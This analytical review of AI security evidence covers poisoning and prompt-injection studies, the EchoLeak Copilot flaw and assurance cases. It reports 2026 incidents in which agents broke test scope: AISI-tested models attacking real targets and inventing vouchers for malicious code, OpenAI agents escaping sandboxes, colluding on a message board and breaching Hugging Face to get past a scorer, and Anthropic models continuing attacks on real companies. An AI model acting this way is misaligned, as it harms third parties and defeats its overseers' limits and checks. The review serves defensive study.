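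These experiments show that a larger training set doesn't automatically dilute a poisoning attack. They don't show that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt the mail agent's model. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the hundreds of billions in some models, although Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size". A backdoor that makes an agent forward files in a particular situation might also need more examples than one that produces gibberish.

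Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, which developers do before release, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. In their language-switching experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A real attacker would also have to get poisoned documents past the developer's data filters.

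Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison the most advanced models. Such an exercise could test the combined effect of the filters, the model's size and the safety training, which no outsider can do on a small budget.

### Prompt injection in newer models

Results for the models of 2026 are hard to compare. In the AgentDojo study by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but those attacks didn't adapt to the model. Non-adaptive attacks also failed against GPT-5 Mini, yet an adaptive attacker succeeded 75% of the time. GPT-5.5 may well be much harder to attack than GPT-5 Mini, but the non-adaptive tests can't show this because no attack succeeded against either model.

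Developers can make a fairer comparison by running the same attacks on an old model and a new one. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra in its safety overview as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. This helps a customer choose between the two, but the mail agent's owner can't use it to work out how many emails a stranger would need. It also can't be compared with the 50% figure for ChatGPT Agent, because in that test government experts attacked a whole product, using ordinary software flaws as well as injected text.

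### Agents that left their assigned scope

All these experiments involve an attack on the component. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent can also break its owner's rules without one.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 hacking test in which seven models made 122 attempts to break into two simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world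 harm.

AISI then studied the behaviour in a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article from Punto Informatico, reports that the agents had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The classifiers were off again. AISI counted how often an agent completed a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in out-of-scope software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates.

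| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July, live internet | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 17 unauthorised actions, in 9 of 43 runs |
| July, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 unauthorised actions, in 1 of 35 runs |
| July, live internet | Five other models | None in 44 runs |
| September, simulation | GPT-6 Astra | Completed attack in 29.2% of runs |
| September, simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed attack in 6.3% of runs |
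| September, simulation | GPT-5.5 | No completed attacks |

The two halves of the table measure different things, so the differences between GPT-5.6 Sol's July and September results aren't evidence that it changed. The July runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Nine out of 43 runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this by itself.

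AISI's instructions explain part of the July behaviour. The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, according to OpenAI, but it didn't cover how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't think these problems account for all of the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

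The September test supports that view. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

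In July the models may have mistaken real people for part of an exercise. In September they may have noticed that the people were simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of the result.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two results can both be right, because most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI built its simulation around a known failure and removed the filters. The 29.2% counts completed attacks, so the rankings may also differ because Astra finishes attacks that Sol starts and abandons. The mail agent's owner can't use either figure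 as a forecast, but the AISI results show that a clearly worded limit in the prompt doesn't always hold.

### When a failed attack is informative

A negative result is more informative if the report states who attacked, what they knew, and how much time and computing power they used. Without these details, "our testers found nothing" could describe an afternoon of testing or a year of it. AISI, for example, has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a text that defeats a model's safety rules on almost any request. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that they succeeded against every system they tested, but that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A figure like this lets a system's owner compare the effort an attack takes with what the attacker could gain.

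But the figure depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI has also found that raising an agent's compute limit changes which tasks it can solve, so an attack that fails under a low limit may succeed under a higher one.

The attackers should also show that they can break something. Nasr and colleagues made this possible to check by running each contest challenge with and without the defence. With GPT-5 as the agent, the success rate per submission rounded to 0.0% both with and without the Protect AI filter, so the low rate with the filter is no evidence that the filter works.

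Independence matters because a defence's designers have a reason to stop looking for weaknesses. But they are also well placed to find them, so Nasr and colleagues want designers to attack their own defences and then make it easy for outsiders to try. The outsiders should get the details of the defence, as the CAISI team got early access to ChatGPT Agent.

Even a thorough test goes out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would breach it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded on all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168.

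The network was in some ways easier to attack than a well-run real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching for intruders, some Windows protections were off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, the same network passed the test against one attacker and failed it against the next. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

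The mail agent's owner would therefore have to repeat her attack tests whenever the model, the prompt, the tools or the filters change, and when attackers get better models. Her provider may replace the model without telling her, so she should record the exact version that each test covered and regularly rerun a small set of past attacks to detect a change. These reruns would show only whether old attacks still fail, so she would also need someone to look for new ones.

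## Incidents and practitioner studies

An incident can expose a mistaken assumption that attack experiments miss, because experiments test routes that somebody thought of in advance. An engineer who reads about an incident should therefore ask which part of the threat model was wrong. Since 2025, companies and researchers have described several incidents in enough detail to answer that question.

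### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product much like the mail agent, answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in June under the name EchoLeak.

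Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the company's data for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, so a stranger's email could end up in the same prompt as confidential files. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the attack an extended variant of one that had already worked on a dozen products. In the earlier versions, injected instructions made the model hide private data in the address of a link, and the data leaked when the user clicked it. EchoLeak required no particular action by the user. Willison expects the same problem in every system that, like the mail agent, combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

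Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a prompt injection attack evaded a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions, then got around a second measure that redacts links. It was a mistake to rely so heavily on a combination of imperfect filters to keep a stranger's text away from the company's files. It was no surprise that the model followed that text, given what the NCSC and others say about current models.

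EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft said that attackers had not reached users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, but outsiders can't search Microsoft's logs to check. The case shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data to it.

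### A false name and a poisoned training set

In May 2026, somebody published a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face. It reached the top of the site's trending list and delivered malware that steals information from users' computers, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). Hugging Face removed the repository after a report from the security company HiddenLayer. Its code fetched the malware only when it ran, so a scan of the stored files would have missed it. CipherWatch puts the number of affected users at 244,000, but this figure needs better confirmation than a news site's headline because download counts also include automated and repeat downloads.

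The malware spread from a public website to developers' computers because the developers ran a stranger's code with their own permissions, not because a model misbehaved. They took a name and a high ranking as evidence of who had published the code. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* calls this a reasonable assumption for researchers and recommends that platforms verify who may publish under a company's name. A signature would also have exposed the fake, but only to users who knew OpenAI's real public key and checked the signature against it.

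Cases of poisoned training data are much harder to document. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, was trained on that text, and users could then get past its safety training. The developer's mistake would have been to assume that nobody publishes text online to influence the models trained on it. But outsiders can't retrain DeepSeek R1 without that text to see whether the weakness disappears, and the model might also have learned similar tricks from the many jailbreaks that people publish openly.

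### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face suffered a far more serious incident two months later. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model not meant for release, on the ExploitGym benchmark. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

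The sandboxes did have access to a shared internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, where they found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and later run commands. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

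OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board in the package store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

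Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but METR thinks most of the effort went into learning how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They probably broke into another company to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI had never switched on.

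Several assumptions failed together. The sandboxes' designers treated the package store as a controlled service, but a flaw made it a route to the internet. They also assumed that agents on separate tasks would stay separate, although the agents shared the store and a login for it. At Hugging Face, the data-processing servers trusted uploaded files too much. The usual division between the component under test and the attacker did not apply, because the component was also the attacker, and no outsider had told it to attack anyone.

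Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They repaired the store and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board. Alarms from a hacking test are easy to dismiss as expected behaviour.

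OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The company says the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that its production instructions and software can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims come from tests OpenAI ran after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

METR's report is independent, within limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period in scope and could remove confidential material. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The investigators took no payment, but they used OpenAI's models for free. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the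 agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their reliance on it weakens METR's account of the agents' motives more than its count of the messages.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs ended in unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises in environments run by Irregular, an outside company. The prompt described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

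One exercise involved a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that scans such packages. In the last exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

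The boundary between the exercise and the internet existed only in the prompt and in the two companies' expectations. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet route before testing could have revealed the problem. It calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test.

That description explains how the models got out better than it explains what they did next. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it kept going. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but warns that three incidents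 in different exercises are not a controlled comparison.

AISI's test from the same summer is also evidence against misconfiguration as the only explanation. Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in that test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given it internet access on purpose. Anthropic's greatest concern in the longer assessment it published in September was Mythos 5's reckless behaviour, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

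### Separating the model from its surroundings

Each incident can be divided into what the model contributed and what ordinary security should have prevented.

| Incident | The model's part | Failures around the model |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Followed instructions in a stranger's email | Filters missed the attack, and Copilot's output could carry data out |
| Fake OpenAI repository | None | Developers ran code without checking who had published it |
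| DeepSeek R1 | Learned from planted text | Data collection let the text in |
| Hugging Face breach | Cheated, cooperated without permission and attacked outsiders | A shared login, flaws in the package store, exposed tokens, and alarms that didn't stop the tests |
| Anthropic's tests | Continued in some runs despite signs that the target was real | Nobody had checked for internet access, and the targets had weak protection |

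Most of the problems in the right-hand column are familiar and have known remedies. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, separation of systems and strong authentication matter as much as ever. An owner can also address these problems without waiting for a better model. For example, the mail agent's owner can check what her agent can reach by trying to connect from inside its environment, which is more reliable than reading the configuration.

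The entries in the middle column affect how long the ordinary failures stay harmless. OpenAI's agents used an exposed token to break into another company, which a person who found one during a job interview's coding exercise would probably not do. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. OpenAI accepts that the models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, so better network controls would contain the behaviour without removing its cause.

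### Missing cases and missing denominators

None of these reports gives the rate at which such incidents happen. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the first rate.

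An owner cannot predict her own agent's behavior from either figure. The model may have had no chance to attack anyone in most of the 481 million transcripts. The relevant denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could reach a real target and had a reason to attack it, but nobody has published that number.

The numerator is just as uncertain. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as 700 misbehaving agents, and those agents did not act independently, because one agent's discovery spread to the others through the board. Other incidents never become public. Anthropic's first disclosure involved three organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusion. These cases would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not looked. A company that keeps fewer records, or doesn't search them, will report fewer incidents than Anthropic whether or not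 its models behave better.

Incident databases have these gaps and some of their own. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, combines three break-ins at three organisations and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Its summary is written by AI. It dates the break-ins from April to July, so it leaves out the January case that Anthropic disclosed later. Counting entries would give one incident with a single cause. Such a database is useful for finding examples, but a rise in its entries could come from more incidents, more disclosure or more press interest.

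Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published a disclosure, so the two companies' 2026 reports appeared nine days apart although the events went back months. The law firm Lowenstein cautions that two such disclosures don't establish a pattern across the industry.

### What practitioners knew and what they worry about

Interviews and surveys can reach people whose systems have never appeared in an incident report. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or respond to attacks on them. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and concluded that academic researchers often assume attackers have more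 access than they do in practice. EchoLeak is consistent with this conclusion, since the attacker needed only an email address.

Both studies predate the agents of 2026. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) examines a system much like the mail agent. The researchers worked with a small or medium-sized company whose software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. They wanted to know which threats current methods would find in the software and whether its developers would use those methods.

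The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers down to eight methods, and applied three of them. The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts threats by STRIDE category for each group of assets. ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third method was ThreatFinderAI, the tool by von der Assen and colleagues. The company's system had ten processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows, but the researchers concentrated on four processes that use AI and the data going in and out of them. They compared each method's findings with OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, one of which didn't apply.

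| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (exhausting resources) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
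| Misinformation | No | No | No |

None of the three methods found more than four of the nine risks. The first method missed prompt injection, even though the system mainly reads emails from strangers. The five risks that all three methods missed mostly concern what happens after the model produces its output, or where the model's parts came from.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on a six-point scale, for qualities such as usefulness, effort and fit with their daily work. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every quality, probably because it automates part of the work. All three methods got their lowest scores for finding threats that involve people, such as developers who rely too much on a model's output. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and doubted that the team would have noticed data leaking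 through cloud services. The developers wanted templates, a short training session, a link to their ticketing system and clear ownership of each task before adopting any method.

The report the developers read already contained the coverage results, so their opinions don't independently confirm those results. They also hadn't applied the methods themselves, so their ratings of effort are guesses. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call the study exploratory and acknowledge that it covers one system and that their matching of threats to OWASP categories involved judgement. The scoring would also give a method no credit for finding a threat outside OWASP's list, however serious.

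The developers said the most valuable findings from the methods were the threats of prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information. EchoLeak combined prompt injection with disclosure of sensitive information in a product that reads email from strangers, so concern about those two threats is well founded. Public incidents provide less evidence for concern about data poisoning, and a company that rents its model can do little about it except choose the provider carefully.

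The incidents of 2026 had more to do with two of the risks that no method found, supply-chain attacks and excessive agency. The fake repository was a supply-chain attack, Mythos 5 carried out another, and OpenAI's agents broke out through a third-party package store. In both companies' test environments, the systems had excessive agency, meaning that they could do more than their tasks required. The developers didn't mention these risks but may have been concerned about them, because the question asked them to choose from threats that the methods had already found. A team that relied on any of the three methods would not have had the chance to consider these risks.

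The developers wanted threats to go into a system where somebody has to deal with them, and that part of their request closely fits the largest incident. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and an alarm in June, and the company's new response plan specifies who must join an investigation and who can stop a test.

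## Assurance arguments and their weak steps

An assurance case links each claim about a system to the evidence behind it, so that someone who learns of a fault can find every conclusion that depended on the faulty part. These links also help people respond to alarms, since an alarm is more useful when people know which claim it contradicts.

### Claims, inferences and evidence

An assurance case is a tree with the claim that matters to the owner at the top, such as "this gateway is secure enough to use". Subclaims support that claim, and evidence such as proofs and test results supports the subclaims. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as reviewers of assurance cases, reports that engineers in safety-critical industries have used them for more than fifty years. The most common notation, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), draws claims as rectangles,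 evidence as circles and the reasoning between them as parallelograms.

The reasoning in an assurance argument can fail even when the evidence is perfect. A matching hash shows that the gateway has the vendor's file, but concluding from this that the classifier is safe leaves out several steps.

The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York and described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and use it to complete a template for part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS case for the learned part of a car's pedestrian emergency brake and counts 34 items of evidence in the full process.

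AMLAS covers models that learn offline from labelled examples, so it suits the malware classifier better than the mail agent. But *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS's safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. A team that followed only AMLAS could therefore write a good assurance case without addressing poisoned labels or swapped weights, and would need its own threat model to cover them.

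Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, concentrates on the quality of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims to imply the claim above them, with any extra condition written out as a side claim that needs its own support. They also want the team to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. To judge whether a piece of evidence $E$ is worth including for a claim $C$, they suggest measures that compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

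$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

Suppose $C$ is "the vendor has not planted a backdoor" and $E$ is a clean result from an expert inspection of the weights. If the only backdoor the vendor would plant is an undetectable one, a clean result is almost equally likely whether or not $C$ is true. The likelihood ratio $P(E \mid C)/P(E \mid \neg C)$ is then about 1 and its logarithm is about 0, so the inspection adds almost no support for $C$.

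### A case for the malware classifier

Suppose the gateway's owner wants to defend this top claim: "Until the next release, the gateway will run the classifier we approved, and it will block at least 99% of the malicious attachments that arrive." In her threat model, the attacker can send any file, buy the product and upload samples to public collections that the vendor trains on, but can't reach the vendor's machines or her own. The numbers in the following case are invented.

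| Subclaim | Evidence | Contribution to the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway runs the approved weights and code | The vendor's signature, and a hash that the gateway recomputes at each start | Connects the other results to the classifier in use |
| Nobody planted examples in the training data | A signed build record, the source of each sample, and an audit of the labels | Makes hidden behaviour less likely |
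| Adding unused material never gets a blocked file through | A proof that the network is monotone, and tests of the feature code | Covers one whole class of edits |
| The classifier blocks at least 99% of recent malware | 10,000 malicious files from after the training period, of which 60 got through | Predicts the miss rate for ordinary malware |
| An attacker with the product can't easily edit malware to get it through | Four weeks of attacks by an outside team that had the weights | Covers edits that the proof leaves out |

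This case is already stronger than what many customers get from a vendor. The sampling result leaves some margin, since the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.75%.

Even if all five subclaims are true, the top claim could be false. Next week somebody may write malware that differs from everything in the 10,000 files and uses an edit the outside team had no time to find. Under Assurance 2.0, the owner would have to add a side claim that this won't happen often, but she has no evidence for it.

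### Unlisted edits and attackers who adapt

The monotonicity proof covers only additions, so it doesn't apply to a malware author who encrypts his code. The best repair is to list each class of edit (additions, removals, recompiling, packing) with the evidence that covers it. The attack team then tests the classes that have no proof. The owner can also handle a class with ordinary code, such as a rule that blocks every program the feature code can't read. That rule will also block some legitimate files, and edits outside the listed classes remain uncovered.

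The 10,000 test files have a different weakness. Their authors mostly weren't trying to beat this release, which may not have existed when they wrote them. Let $m_0$ be the miss rate on such files, and let $a$ be the share of incoming malware from attackers who have found an edit that always works. The overall miss rate is then

$$m = (1 - a)\,m_0 + a$$

With $m_0 = 0.6\%$, the top claim becomes false once $a$ exceeds about 0.4%. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of $m_0$ but no information about $a$, which depends on what attackers do.

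This is why the case needs the attack team. A fixed set of known attacks is no substitute, because adaptive attacks have broken many defences whose published attack success rates were near zero. If the team goes four weeks without a success, the owner can say that the attack is probably not easy, but not that a better-equipped attacker will also need four weeks.

### Rates that nobody can demonstrate

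A gateway that blocks 99% of malicious attachments would let 1,000 through each year if it received 100,000. To expect only one a year, the owner would need a miss rate of one in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 malicious files without a single miss. Those files would all have to be representative of next year's malware, and she can't get such a sample.

She can instead accept a less accurate classifier if the gateway also opens every attachment on an isolated machine and monitors what it does. If the classifier and this second check each miss 1% of malware, and their misses are independent, one malicious file in 10,000 gets past both, or ten a year.

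Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose a tenth of the classifier's misses have a cause that also defeats the isolated machine, such as malware that stays encrypted until a certain date. The share that gets past both barriers is then

$$0.01 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.00109$$

or about 109 files a year, eleven times as many as before. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, gives the general form of the problem. Redundant components may depend on the same software or power supply, and components that each passed verification can still fail together when their assumptions conflict.

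### Assumptions and tools that the evidence shares

The classifier's case also has shared assumptions, because the proof, the sampling test and the attack results all rely on the same feature code. If that code skips files inside nested archives, a test set without nested archives won't reveal the error, and the proof will apply to lists of numbers that don't describe the file.

The labels are another shared dependency. If the vendor uses other companies' antivirus products to decide which test files are malicious, malware that all those products miss is never counted as malware in the test. The classifier may miss it too, since it probably learned from similar labels. Owners can look for shared dependencies by asking what would have to be wrong for each piece of evidence to be misleading, then checking the answers that recur, although this won't find a dependency that nobody recognises.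 For the gateway, the checks are a second implementation of the feature code and a sample of files that analysts label by hand.

Some evidence is independent. The monotonicity proof, for example, holds even if someone poisoned the training data, so malware can't get past the classifier through a backdoor triggered by added material. Poisoning could still teach the network to give one family of malware a low score even without added material.

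The proof depends on verification tools, and some of these have produced false proofs. The usual remedy is a certificate that a second program checks. But if the vendor gets monotonicity by avoiding negative weights, anyone can confirm it with a few lines of code that check the sign of every weight except the biases. Rounding preserves monotonicity as long as the order of operations stays fixed, because it can make two different numbers equal but can't reverse their order. The owner still has to trust the compiler, the hardware and the program that computes the hash.

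### New weights

The vendor ships new weights every month, and each release changes the component that most of the evidence describes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that nobody may presume evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change.

The work this causes depends on the kind of evidence. The search for negative weights takes seconds, the vendor can rerun the sampling test overnight, and replaying a stored set of past attacks takes little longer. Four weeks of human attacks don't fit into a monthly cycle. The owner can schedule them twice a year and after any large change, but between rounds her subclaim about skilled attackers relies on results for weights she no longer uses.

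The mail agent's provider can change the model without notice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that such updates undermine the usual assumption that the approved configuration stays the same. The agent's owner could pay for a version that doesn't change, if the provider offers one.

The gateway's owner can defend a narrower claim than the one she started with. She can say that this release runs the signed weights and that adding to a file never unblocks it. She could add that the release missed about 0.6% of last quarter's malware, and that a named team with the weights failed to get past it in four weeks. Each part has evidence, though an insurer or a regulator may find this less satisfying than "blocks 99% of malicious attachments".

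### Recording defeaters

GSN distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a supported argument against the claim itself. If the claim is that a classifier blocks 99% of recent malware, a new sample in which it misses 3% would support a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater adds a fact that weakens the argument for the claim. If 4,000 of the 10,000 test files turn out to be near-copies of training files, the test is much weaker evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true.

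In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers to see how teams record such doubts, and found the documentation ad hoc and inconsistent. From the papers and their own experience they derived 16 criteria for a good record, including who raised the doubt, which version it concerns, what risk remains after mitigation, and what should prompt the team to review it again. They propose a card that organizes this information under who, what, when, where, why and how.

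For the gateway, one card might record that the attack team got a file through by encrypting it, that the feature code could extract almost nothing from it, and that the gateway now blocks programs it cannot read. It would also list the remaining risk, perhaps a business partner who has an exemption, and note that the fix would need another review if a new archive format appeared. That last entry could be the most valuable, because the engineer who fixed the problem may have left by then.

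Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep the objections they rejected, with the reasons, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a doubt was answered or never raised. They warn that poor records make it possible to game an audit. For instance, a vendor could fill its case with objections that are easy to answer.

There is little evidence for the cards so far. Gohar and colleagues applied them to two systems and left user studies to future work. Their study doesn't test whether better records lead to better decisions, though this is plausible. No record can show that the list of defeaters is complete, although Assurance 2.0 does require the team to write down the doubts it has decided to accept.

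### Numbers for confidence

A reader of a large case would like to know how much to believe the top claim. Several methods calculate this from estimates for the lower parts of the tree. In Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, each claim gets three numbers that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ observations in favour of the claim and $s$ against it,

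$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where $W$ is usually 2. The uncertainty starts at 1 and shrinks as observations accumulate, so the method can separate "we have seen failures" from "we haven't looked".

The reasoning gets numbers too. Leaving the uncertainty aside, an engineer estimates how likely a claim $C$ is if its premise $E$ holds and if it doesn't, and combines the two:

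$$P(C) = P(E)\,P(C \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(C \mid \neg E)$$

Suppose the gateway's owner is 99% sure that the sampling test was done properly. She thinks the classifier has a 60% chance of doing as well next month if the test was proper, and a 10% chance if it was faulty. Her confidence in next month's performance is then 59.5%. Halving her doubt about the test would raise this only to 59.75%, whereas raising the 60% to 80% would raise it to 79.3%. If she was about to pay for a second audit of the test, she could better spend the money on addressing the threat from attackers.

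That is a good use of the numbers, because it compares two options under the same assumptions. It is much more doubtful to read the result as the probability that the gateway is safe. The result is calculated from a guess of 60%, so its extra decimal place does not reflect greater accuracy.

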